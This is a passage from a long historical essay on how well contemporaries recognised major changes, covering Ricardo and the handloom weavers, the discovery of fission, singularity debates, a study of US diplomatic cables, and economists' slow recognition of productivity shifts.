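If each handloom weaver had one loom, only about one loom in eighteen was powered when Ricardo wrote his chapter. The chapter came early enough to be useful, since most of the weavers' difficulties were still to come. But the power loom cannot explain all their earlier hardship. By some accounts weavers earned 40 shillings a week in the good years before 1800, so their pay had halved by 1806, when almost nobody was using power looms. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had risen from 108,000 in 1788, so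 crowding was probably responsible for much of the early damage. If the weavers' distress did change Ricardo's mind, he may have reached a sound general conclusion from a case that only partly fitted it.

Parliament was rather late to measure the decline. In 1835 a select committee calculated that a weaver's weekly pay had bought about 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers already knew their pay bought less, and the committee existed because they had been petitioning for help.

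Ricardo explained how machines might reduce employment, but he left out much of what workers understood about the change from living through it. In the 1960s the historian E. P. Thompson emphasised that factory workers lost control over their time and worked long, monotonous hours under supervision. Weavers in the good years may have worked four days a week. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that weavers had few other jobs to go to, though some accounts say they stayed at their looms out of stubbornness when factories paid better. By 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 weavers.

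### From the factory floor to a name

Some observers noticed the Industrial Revolution well before it had a name. The magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress in British manufacturing over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". He credited steam engines and machinery for wool and cotton, backed by capital and skill, which is still a reasonable short explanation.

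The mathematician Charles Babbage, best known for designing calculating engines, spent about ten years visiting workshops and factories in Britain and Europe. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he added a point to Smith's account of pin making: an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. In Babbage's figures, daily pay in the pin trade ran from 4½ pence for a boy to 6 shillings, sixteen times as much, for the man who whitened the pins. An employer who hired a craftsman to make whole pins would have to pay him the highest rate even while he did the boy's work.

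Babbage also guessed at what might come after coal. He suggested that Iceland might one day export power by using its volcanic heat and ice to liquefy gases. Iceland's natural energy did become the basis of an export industry, but the product is aluminium, smelted with electricity from rivers and geothermal heat.

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist, described the factory in 1835 as a "vast automaton" that combined machines and people under one source of power. He saw that manufacturers wanted machines to replace skilled men, partly because these men went on strike. He was much less reliable about working conditions, and thought the children he saw in cotton mills were like "lively elves" who enjoyed their work.

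Friedrich Engels read Ure and used his work as evidence against the manufacturers. Engels had worked at his family's firm in Manchester, and in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) he wrote of an industrial revolution whose historical importance was "only now beginning to be recognised". He was right about its importance, but in the same book he predicted that the English poor would almost certainly rise up violently, and they never did. When an English edition appeared in 1892, he left the prediction in and attributed it to youthful ardour.

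The phrase "industrial revolution" predates Engels. A French diplomat, Louis-Guillaume Otto, wrote in 1799 that one was under way in France. The economist Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to England in 1837, comparing what Watt and the cotton manufacturer Richard Arkwright had done there with the political revolution in France. It became familiar in English only after 1884, when friends of the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee, who had died young, published his lectures. Toynbee said the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the replacement of medieval regulations by competition. Historians still use the name, but few would now put that explanation first.

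### Whether the economists expected growth to last

Wrigley argued in *The Classical Economists and the Industrial Revolution* (1987) that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had good reasons not to expect the sustained growth in income per person that followed. In what he called an organic economy, land supplied food and nearly everything else, including wool, leather, timber, firewood and fodder for horses. To produce more, people had to farm worse land or work the same land harder. Each extra worker added less than the one before, so growth would slow down and stop.

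Coal removed this limit, because it came from plants that had grown millions of years earlier. By Wrigley's rough rule, a ton of coal gives as much heat as an acre of woodland can supply in a year. British mines produced about 15 million tons in 1800, so replacing that coal with firewood would have taken about 15 million acres of woodland, nearly half the area of England. Smith had noticed that British manufacturers tended to settle near coal, but he did not see that this undermined his limit.

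Other historians give the economists more credit. Maxine Berg, in *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy* (1980), found that machinery was at the centre of economic debate between 1815 and 1848, and that many participants were optimistic about machinery. Ricardo himself wrote in an 1820 encyclopaedia article that even the richest country in Europe was still far from the limit to growth, and that a country that reached it could go on growing indefinitely by importing food.

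Wrigley's argument therefore fits Smith and Malthus better than it fits Ricardo or the generation after him, since believing in a distant limit is different from expecting stagnation soon. But even the optimists usually relied on trade and ingenuity. Hardly any of them explained why coal made this period of growth different from earlier ones that had faded, so where they were mistaken, they were mistaken about causes as well as the future.

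### Rapid change inside a slow average

Modern statistics make the economists' caution easier to understand. In *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts and Harley (1992) defended estimates far below those historians had used since the 1960s. They put growth in output per person at about 0.17% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.52% from 1800 to 1830, compared with Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's earlier figures of 0.52% and 1.61%. On the newer estimates, someone born in 1760 who lived to seventy would have seen output per person rise by about a quarter, rather than nearly double.

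The main reason for the difference is the weight that each calculation gives to cotton. Crafts estimated that cotton output grew by almost 13% a year in the 1780s. But if an industry makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 13%, while everything else grows by 1%, the whole economy grows by

0.01 × 13% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.12%

The cotton boom, the fastest industrial boom anyone had seen, would have added about an eighth of a percentage point to economic growth. By 1811–1813 cotton was 7–8% of the economy, but its growth had slowed to around 5%, so it added only about a third of a point. Economists later had similar trouble detecting the effect of computers in the productivity figures.

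Nobody in 1800 had national accounts, and customs and wage records, though accurate enough, gave very different impressions of whether a revolution was happening. Customs records showed much more dramatic change than the average across the economy. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in 1784–1786 to 42% in 1814–1816, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, and imports of raw cotton grew more than elevenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s. Someone who followed wages would have seen very little change, since real wages across the economy stayed roughly flat until at least the 1820s.

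In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), Berg and Hudson objected that national averages conceal too much. Industrial change was concentrated in a few regions, and much of it depended on women and children, whose work is badly recorded in the statistics. Trades that still used hand tools might also have reorganised without adding new machinery. The change was hard to track at the time, and historians have not fully settled the matter even with two centuries of extra evidence, so it would be unfair to judge Ricardo or Malthus against a single correct answer.

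### Fifteen months from a discovery to a bomb design

Physicists took much less time to understand nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the experiments he had in mind, in which researchers fired particles at nuclei and nearly always missed, so the equipment used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and began looking for a way round the problem. He thought that if a neutron could break a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the reaction might sustain itself. He patented the idea in 1934 but did not know which element would work.

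The answer was uranium, which Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already bombarding with neutrons in 1934. They almost certainly split some of the nuclei, but they thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. For four years, scientists at some of the best laboratories in the world produced fission without recognizing it. In December 1938 Fermi received a Nobel Prize, in part for the supposed new elements. About a week later, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that their bombarded uranium contained barium, whose atoms are only a little more than half as heavy as uranium's.

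Hahn wrote about the barium to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. Within days, over Christmas, she and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that could stretch until it divided in two. The electric repulsion between the two pieces would push them apart with an energy of about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about four from a burning carbon atom. Meitner also reached about the same figure by a separate method. She calculated that the pieces together would weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and used Einstein's equation to convert the missing mass into energy.

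By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had shown that each fission released more than one neutron on average, so Szilard's chain reaction was possible. A bomb still looked impractical. The French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that it would take tens of tonnes of ordinary uranium to sustain a reaction, too much for any aircraft to carry.

In March 1940 Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, asked a different question. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the lighter form, uranium-235, which splits most easily. They calculated how much of it would explode if someone could separate it from the rest. In a small lump most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. In a large enough lump, more of them hit nuclei than escape, and the reaction grows. The average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus is

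λ = 1 / (nσ)

where *n* is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the size of the target that each nucleus presents. Nobody had measured σ for pure uranium-235, so they took it to be 10<sup>−23</sup> square centimetres. That made λ about 2.6 centimetres. A sphere with a radius of about 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimetres, would be just big enough. It would weigh about 600 grams.

The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, not 600 grams, because the target is much smaller than they assumed. Mass rises with the cube of the radius, so underestimating the radius by a factor of about four meant underestimating the mass by a factor of about eighty. An error that large would have ruined most forecasts, but an aircraft could carry 50 kilograms as easily as 600 grams, so their conclusion that a bomb was possible still held.

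The same theory described an explosion too fast for anyone to follow by watching. If each fission causes two more, about 80 doublings are enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium-235. Each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. In practice the metal blows apart before all of it can react, and Frisch and Peierls allowed for that. They understood the process five years before anyone set off such an explosion.

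In their memorandum, they also warned that no shelter could withstand such a weapon, that the wind would spread deadly radioactivity, and that the number of civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. Before either of them had seen any uranium-235, they gave an early statement of nuclear deterrence, writing that if Germany had the weapon, the only effective reply might be the threat to use another.

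Other physicists had the same theory but did not reach the same answer. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known scientist in the German programme, was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima. Secret recordings show that at first he did not believe the news and thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Within about a week he gave his fellow prisoners a roughly correct account of how the bomb worked. Historians still argue about why he had not worked it out earlier, but he clearly could understand the bomb once he had a reason to do the calculation properly.

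The public knew much less, and after 1940 that was mostly due to secrecy. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and newspapers had covered the subject. Then American journals began withholding new results, and in 1943 US censors asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb, and security agents asked him where he had got his information. He and his editor had used science published before the secrecy began. Six days after Hiroshima the American government released a long report by the physicist Henry Smyth, and anyone willing to work through it could learn the main principles.

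Fission was easier to understand than industrialisation because the most important question, whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft, depended on a few quantities that physicists could measure or estimate. Ricardo had no comparable quantities from which to calculate how many weavers a power loom would replace, or how soon another trade would hire them. Physicists and officials disagreed as much as the economists had about questions that could not be calculated in this way. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build its own bomb. A group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned in June 1945 that it might take only a few. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

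### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post on Bactra, that the Industrial Revolution was itself a singularity that was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but finds that the long nineteenth century had everything people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, but in ways that even geniuses could not forecast. People's surroundings, minds and societies changed profoundly. Old limits of space and time disappeared. The journey from London to Edinburgh, for example, shrank from about ten days by coach to about twelve hours by train.

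Shalizi's most interesting candidates are markets and bureaucracies, which he nominates as superhuman minds because they process information on a vast scale, keep expanding, and operate without regard for the people inside them. He does not claim that they are intelligent in the way a person is. A reader who agrees with Vinge that a singularity requires minds more capable than human ones can therefore accept almost everything on Shalizi's list and still say that no singularity took place.

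Damien Sullivan had made a similar argument in a 1998 post, "been there, done that", collected by Finney and colleagues. He compared the market to an ocean of minds that forms large structures when it needs them, then dissolves them. He said it had turned into a war machine fifty-five years earlier and sent people to the Moon thirty years earlier. He thought the singularity had already happened, or was still going on, as a product of "language, money, writing, and law".

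Sullivan also argued that other societies could understand a Western product and still be unable to make it, because making it depended on widespread literacy, reliable contracts and trust between strangers. If so, understanding a change gives people less power over it than they might hope. He joked that in the future human beings could dissolve into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist saw only a modest rise in national output. This roughly fits Britain around 1800, where the Crafts and Harley estimates show only modest growth in output during a major transformation.

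If Shalizi and Sullivan are right, we have direct evidence of what people can understand of a singularity while living through it. Colquhoun noticed it, Babbage explained part of it, and Engels had a good idea of its importance. Shalizi is less optimistic. He alludes to Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva, a symbol of wisdom, flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. Shalizi suggests that it is now late afternoon. The philosopher Arthur Danto explained such delays more precisely by pointing out that some true descriptions of an event depend on what happens later.

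Even now, people disagree about when the Industrial Revolution ended. The economic historian Brad DeLong took up Shalizi's idea but divided the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns into which the world was likely to grow. His end date is 92 years later than Shalizi's.

### Change without a precedent

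The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon thinks comparisons like these can miss what is new about the future people now expect. In *History Begins in the Future* (2018), he defines unprecedented change as the arrival of something with no earlier state from which it could have developed. A kingdom that becomes a republic is still the same country. But a sentient machine that replaced humans as the main actor in history would be a new subject rather than a later stage of humanity, and human history would not explain it.

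In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, Simon (2017) argues that historians usually make sense of something by finding its origins and precursors, and that this "domesticates" the new. His main example is the debate over the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age in which humans have altered the whole planet. Some scholars date its start to the steam engine, some to the beginning of farming, and some to hunters eleven thousand years ago. Such an early date may make the problem seem less urgent. Simon calls this way of thinking self-defeating because it describes as continuous a change that people are supposed to treat as unprecedented.

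Weavers' grandchildren eventually earned more than the weavers had, but the history of the power loom does not show that workers would recover from machines able to do every job. Ricardo had already distinguished the two cases in a letter of 1821.

The objection proves less about comprehension than it seems to, because people can expect a complete break and be wrong. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, Simon describes how Western societies picture the future. He groups the singularity with nuclear war and climate catastrophe, and says his argument does not depend on whether any of them will happen. Hauber (2021), in *The Theoretical Past*, a review of Simon's book and three others, notes that Simon's is more about the expectation of unprecedented change than the change itself, and that its stress on rupture leaves out the more ordinary ways historians come to understand things.

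In University of Oulu's *The Future Lasts Forever*, the philosopher of history Georg Gangl gives the best reply to Simon and Tamm's claim in *Historical Futures* (2021) that the future had changed immensely since the heyday of Western modernity. Gangl objects that only people's ideas about the future can have changed, since the future has not happened yet. Whatever happens will depend causally on the present, which depends on the past. However strange a future event is, it will have causes that historians can look for, and scientists can use models and simulations to study where present trends might lead.

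The case of fission supports Gangl's point and extends it. Nuclear war is one of Simon's examples, and a nuclear weapon had no precedent in 1940. But the weapon had a history that anyone with access could trace through Leicester, Rome, Berlin and Birmingham. Frisch and Peierls did not need a precedent because they had a theory. People who face something new may therefore do better to ask what they can calculate about it than which earlier event it most resembles.

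The reply does not answer Vinge, however. A historian might trace a superhuman machine back to its chips, training data and builders, and still have no idea why it acted as it did. Tracing the machine's origins is only part of explaining it, and might be easier than understanding its behavior.

Simon still wants to draw on the past. He proposes thinking of history as a series of unprecedented changes, so that people are at least familiar with this kind of change. He points to Samuel Moyn's *The Last Utopia* (2010), which dates human rights to the 1970s and spends most of its length arguing that earlier ideas were not early versions of them. A history of something new can therefore be written without giving it precursors. But once Simon allows earlier breaks to help people make sense of the next one, it is reasonable to ask how well observers understood those breaks, and the records of 1821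 and 1940 are useful again.

Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied writers, mainly American, who from the 1960s onwards looked forward to a posthuman future and wrote about freezing the dead, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found that they imagined a transition with both continuity and radical change, and borrowed much of it from familiar liberal ideas about free individuals and markets. If a real transition also combined the two, the history of the weavers could still help people understand what happened to wages, even if it didn't help them understand the new minds.

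## Tests of contemporary judgement in archives and economic data

When writing about the Industrial Revolution or fission, historians mostly quote observers who turned out to be right, or wrong in interesting ways. Researchers have come close to a fairer test by using diplomatic cables and official forecasts of economic growth, which also include uninteresting mistakes. Two philosophers had already argued that even the best observers must do badly on parts of such a test.

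### The ideal chronicler

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including what other people are thinking, and writes it all down at once. On 23 May 1618, the chronicler would record that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a window, but could not write that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. *What did Danto show?* gives another of his examples, the birth of Isaac Newton, which the chronicler could record only as an ordinary birth.

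Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an event by referring to later events. Historians use such sentences constantly, and much of what they mean by an event's significance can only be stated this way. *Danto's Dialectic* treats this as a defence of history, because the distance in time that sceptics see as a barrier to knowing the past is what makes historical knowledge possible. According to First Things' *Nonfixity of past*, the philosopher David Weberman went further and argued that later events change the past event itself as well as our description of it.

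Danto's argument is about judging significance. The chronicler can still notice and track everything, and can explain a good deal, because an event's causes come before it. But the argument also applies to noticing some kinds of change. "Productivity growth sped up in 1995" is a narrative sentence, because one good year is a speed-up only if more good years follow. Anyone who wants to say that a lasting change has begun must wait to see whether it lasts or risk being wrong.

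In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. The argument depends on the second premise. If people could say today what they will discover tomorrow, they would have discovered it already. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel and, by explaining what a wheel is, invents it.

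Popper thought his argument still allowed some social predictions. An economist can still say what will probably follow if a government caps rents. People can also foresee some consequences of a discovery without making it. In 1939 physicists did not know how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, but they could have predicted that governments would want one if it needed only a few kilograms. Popper's argument leaves open whether a more capable outsider could predict what a slower society would discover. It has no bearing on whether people can notice, track or explain what has already happened.

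### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto showed that contemporaries cannot be certain of an event's significance, but they might still guess it correctly most of the time. Risi et al. (2019) tested this on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979. Most concerned routine business, such as officials' travel plans and embassy receptions.

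The diplomats had not rated the historical importance of their cables, so the researchers built an importance score from 22 labels that the diplomats had attached for other reasons. Two historians who knew the period chose and weighted the labels. Secret cables gained points, as did those marked "Cherokee", which meant that they needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Administrative cables lost points.

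The researchers measured a cable's later significance by whether it was included in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy. Government historians compile it decades after the events, and the law requires it to be thorough, accurate and reliable. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,100.

The researchers also built an approximation of Danto's chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the full text of the 1973–1978 cables, thousands of other features, and the historians' choices. The model then had to pick out the 168 cables that the historians would select from the 321,654 for 1979.

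| | Diplomats' importance score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Of these, chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Precision (share of picks that were right) | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall (share of the 168 that it found) | 10.1% | 16.1% |

A random pick would have been right about once in 1,900 attempts. Though both results look poor, the diplomats' labels were about 40 times better than chance and the model about 260 times better. Much of the difficulty came from the number of cables. When Risi and Sharma mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the importance score separated the two groups well, reaching 0.86 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 means no errors. On the full set it reached only 0.05. Judging in 1900 which of a dozen new technologies would matter most was closer to the easier task.

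The historians were also choosing documents rather than events. An important negotiation may produce hundreds of cables, and the official record has room for only a few. Of the ten cables with the highest importance scores, eight concerned events that are still considered major, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms. The researchers read the model's 173 wrong picks and found that 83 were about the same subjects as its correct ones. If those count as correct, the model's precision rises from 13.5% to 55%. The researchers did not report the same check for the diplomats, whose precision might also have risen considerably.

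The model's worst misses are closer to what Danto had in mind. Among cables in the official record, it gave its second-lowest score to one about a departmental policy against hiring gay people. The diplomats had filed the cable as administrative and left it unclassified. Historians now see it as part of an important moment in gay rights history, but that view depends on the decades of campaigning and legislation that followed.

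In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Connelly blames the diplomats' many false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present". This is a little unfair, because the diplomats used their labels to show who should read a cable and how soon, and a message can be extremely urgent one day and of no interest a few days later. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the study, thought it a useful test but noted that inclusion in the official record depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians.

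The study provides much less evidence about technology. Between 1973 and 1979 biologists learned to move genes between organisms, computer scientists designed the basic protocols of the internet, and Apple began selling home computers. Embassies had little reason to report on most of this, and historians of foreign policy had little reason to look for it. A technology's importance also depends mainly on how widely people adopt it, which a single document rarely shows. The study also doesn't compare periods of rapid and slow change, so its results cannot show whether rapid change makes significance harder to judge.

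### How long economists took to notice

Economic forecasts avoid some of these problems. Forecasters write down a number each year, and within a decade or so other economists can say roughly what the right number was. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) uses such forecasts to study two large changes in the growth of American labour productivity (output per hour of work). Productivity grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% a year in the 1970s, and nearly 3% a year in the late 1990s.

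The president's Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.8% in 1970. It lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists therefore needed about five years to appreciate the full size of the slowdown, and academic economists began to agree that it had happened only in the late 1970s. The speed-up of the 1990s, which most economists now date from the middle of the decade, took about as long:

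| Estimate made early in | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

In 1997, with the speed-up already under way, two of the three estimates were lower than in 1995 and the other had not moved.

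Productivity growth jumps around from year to year, partly because firms do not hire and fire as quickly as their sales change. A typical fluctuation was about as large as the changes in trend that economists were trying to detect. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced the forecasts very well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The rule, a simple Kalman filter, treats about an eighth of each surprise as lasting and the rest as noise. If growth rises permanently from 1.5% to 2.5% and there is no noise, the estimate is only about 1.6% after one year. The estimate takes nearly six years to cover half the distance to 2.5% and about nineteen to cover nine-tenths.

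That seems very slow, but a faster rule has drawbacks too. With nearly double the weight on surprises, the estimate would have fallen from 2.8% in January 1974 to 1.3% in January 1975, then risen to 1.9% two years later. Forecasters who followed it would have announced a collapse in productivity growth and then reversed much of the downgrade. If changes in trend are small compared with ordinary fluctuations, reacting slowly is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms.

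Poor data made the productivity speed-up of the 1990s harder to recognise. The figures available in January 1997 showed productivity growing by 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, which looked like a slowdown. By January 1999 statisticians had revised the figure for 1996 to 2.5%. With accurate data, forecasters would have been closer to the truth in 1997 but might still not have seen a speed-up. When Edge and colleagues applied their rule to the revised figures, it gave 1.7% in 1997, compared with 1.0% using the data of the time, but by 2001 it had risen only to 2.0%.

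*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) notes that economists' views of long-run growth changed greatly within a short period. It infers that the underlying rate changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both. The next slowdown supports this inference. By early 2004 the professional forecasters had raised their estimate to 2.6%, but productivity growth slowed again within about two years.

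Late recognition can also alter the change itself. In Edge and colleagues' economic model, people who immediately recognised a permanent speed-up would expect to be richer later, so they would work and invest less at first. People who thought it was temporary would instead work and invest more. The second pattern is closer to the boom of the late 1990s, so the boom may have depended partly on people not recognising that the speed-up was permanent.

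### What Greenspan saw in 1996

Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan noticed the speed-up well before most forecasters. In an October 1996 speech (Federal Reserve 1996), he asked whether all the activity around new technology was "mere wheel spinning". He suspected it was not, because he distrusted the output data and because major innovations take time to become productive. Motor vehicles, for example, had first needed highways and service stations.

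*How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) traces how the Fed's interest-rate committee came to agree. Its members first formed impressions from anecdotes, and then they, Greenspan above all, began to mistrust the data and the forecasts. An account quoted in their *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth* lists some early signs. Orders for high-technology equipment picked up in 1993, when the economy was still sluggish. Then hourly pay and profit margins rose while prices stayed under control.

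The second sign is more informative. Suppose hourly pay rises by 4%, while firms' prices and their other costs rise by 2%. If workers produced no more per hour, labour costs per item would rise by 4% and profit margins would shrink. If margins hold steady or grow, output per hour must have risen by at least about 2%, even if official figures show a smaller rise.

That November, *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy* (Wessel, 1996) reported a related oddity that Fed staff had found. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Improving our understanding of productivity*, official estimates showed flat productivity among unincorporated businesses, such as many doctors' offices. But the dollar value these businesses added per hour had risen about as fast since 1992 as it had in incorporated ones. Both could be true only if prices had risen much faster in the unincorporated businesses.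 More likely, statisticians had overestimated those price rises.

The American Prospect accepts that Greenspan recognised the speed-up in productivity early, but disputes the usual explanation of why this let him keep interest rates low. Productivity is output divided by hours, so if official figures understated productivity growth, they also understated output growth. The economy's capacity and its actual output were both higher than people thought, so it had no more slack than before. A hidden speed-up in productivity therefore couldn't justify low interest rates unless Greenspan also had some reason to think that inflation would stay down.

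The official data began to support Greenspan's view in 1999. The FRED Blog explains that a comprehensive revision started counting business software as investment, and that this and other changes raised estimated productivity growth for the 1990s. Greenspan had been about three years ahead of the forecasters, but a reader in early 1997 had little reason to believe him. Alan Blinder, an eminent economist who had been his deputy at the Fed until the year before, put long-run growth at 1.1%, and the figures published at the time supported that estimate.

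The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* reviewed the episode in July 2026 for policymakers wondering whether AI was about to raise productivity in the same way. Of the evidence Greenspan used, pay, prices and profits give a better test than equipment orders, because they respond to what the equipment produces. Equipment orders were also very strong in 1999, when telephone companies were laying optical cable that would sit unused for years.

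### Computers and dynamos

The puzzle in Greenspan's speech was already nine years old. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traced the sentence to the *New York Times Book Review*. It appears almost as an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), a review of Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's book about American manufacturing.

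Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the main explanations economists had offered for the paradox. One was that computers were not in fact everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the economy and its capital, much as cotton had in the 1780s. Another was that the heaviest users of computers were in industries such as finance and insurance, whose output is hard to measure. Triplett also suspected that people were counting innovations wrongly. If an economy with 100 products gains ten new ones in a year, then once it has 200 products it must gain twenty a year to match that rate. People may therefore feel that they have never seen so many new products even when the rate of innovation is unchanged or falling.

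David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, suggested that economists should wait for computers to raise productivity. He pointed out that people in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity, that it was not yet visible in the productivity statistics. Power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

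Factory owners were slow partly because they first used electricity as a substitute for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. According to History News Network, this forced owners to build their factories several floors high around the engine. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts gained little.

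The larger gains came when factory owners put a separate motor on each machine, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and few owners would demolish a profitable factory to get one. The cost of replacing sound buildings explains at least as much of the delay as managers' habits of mind, the explanation given in AcaWiki's *The dynamo and the computer*. Productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

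David published his comparison five years before American productivity growth sped up, so it deserves more credit than an explanation fitted afterwards. It is also a risky argument to rely on, because a believer in any disappointing invention can say that its effects are still to come. David's version was better than that because it included a mechanism people could check, for example by looking at whether firms were reorganising their work around computers or only adding them to existing routines. Economists still disagreed about the causes after the speed-up arrived. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that, after allowing for the business cycle, the speed-up was confined to durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of the comparison, argues that slow diffusion, poor measurement and the time people need to learn are all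 normal effects of a technology with many uses, so economists need not choose between them.

Greenspan and David both understood something the productivity figures did not yet show. In 1900 people could notice electricity without statistics, since there were lamps in the streets and engineers could explain exactly how a dynamo worked. But people could not easily see how much electricity would change the economy, because most of the factories it would change did not exist yet.

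### Jumps in the history of technology

Productivity figures average over millions of workplaces, which smooths out abrupt changes. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), the research group AI Impacts instead examined individual measures of technological performance to find out how often progress jumps far above its earlier trend. The group expressed each jump as the number of years of progress that arrived early. Suppose a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

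The group examined 38 trends and counted any jump that put a measure at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. It found 88 such jumps in 20 of the trends, and 39 of them put the measure at least a century ahead. Many occurred in patchy data, which made the earlier trend hard to determine. After the group set those aside, ten events remained that had clearly put some measure more than a hundred years ahead.

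*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. Several famous inventions are missing, including penicillin. It caused no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked quite well and its main disadvantage was that it was much more unpleasant to take. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump of ten years or more.

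About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. The researchers looked for inventions that sounded discontinuous, so AI Impacts (2019) says its cases are probably heavily skewed and treats its figures as a loose upper limit for technologies in general. The choice of measure also affects the answer. The 1858 telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

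Whether a development looks like a break from the past also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a straight line or an exponential curve, it was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been growing hyperbolically, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Extended forward, that curve reached infinite size by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

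Grace calculates that the average trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years. The rate is low because the average includes many centuries in which little happened. Nine of the ten jumps fall between 1858 and 1987, or about one every fourteen years across all the trends. She also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes of pace. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should expect further fast progress, even if they cannot yet explain the jump.

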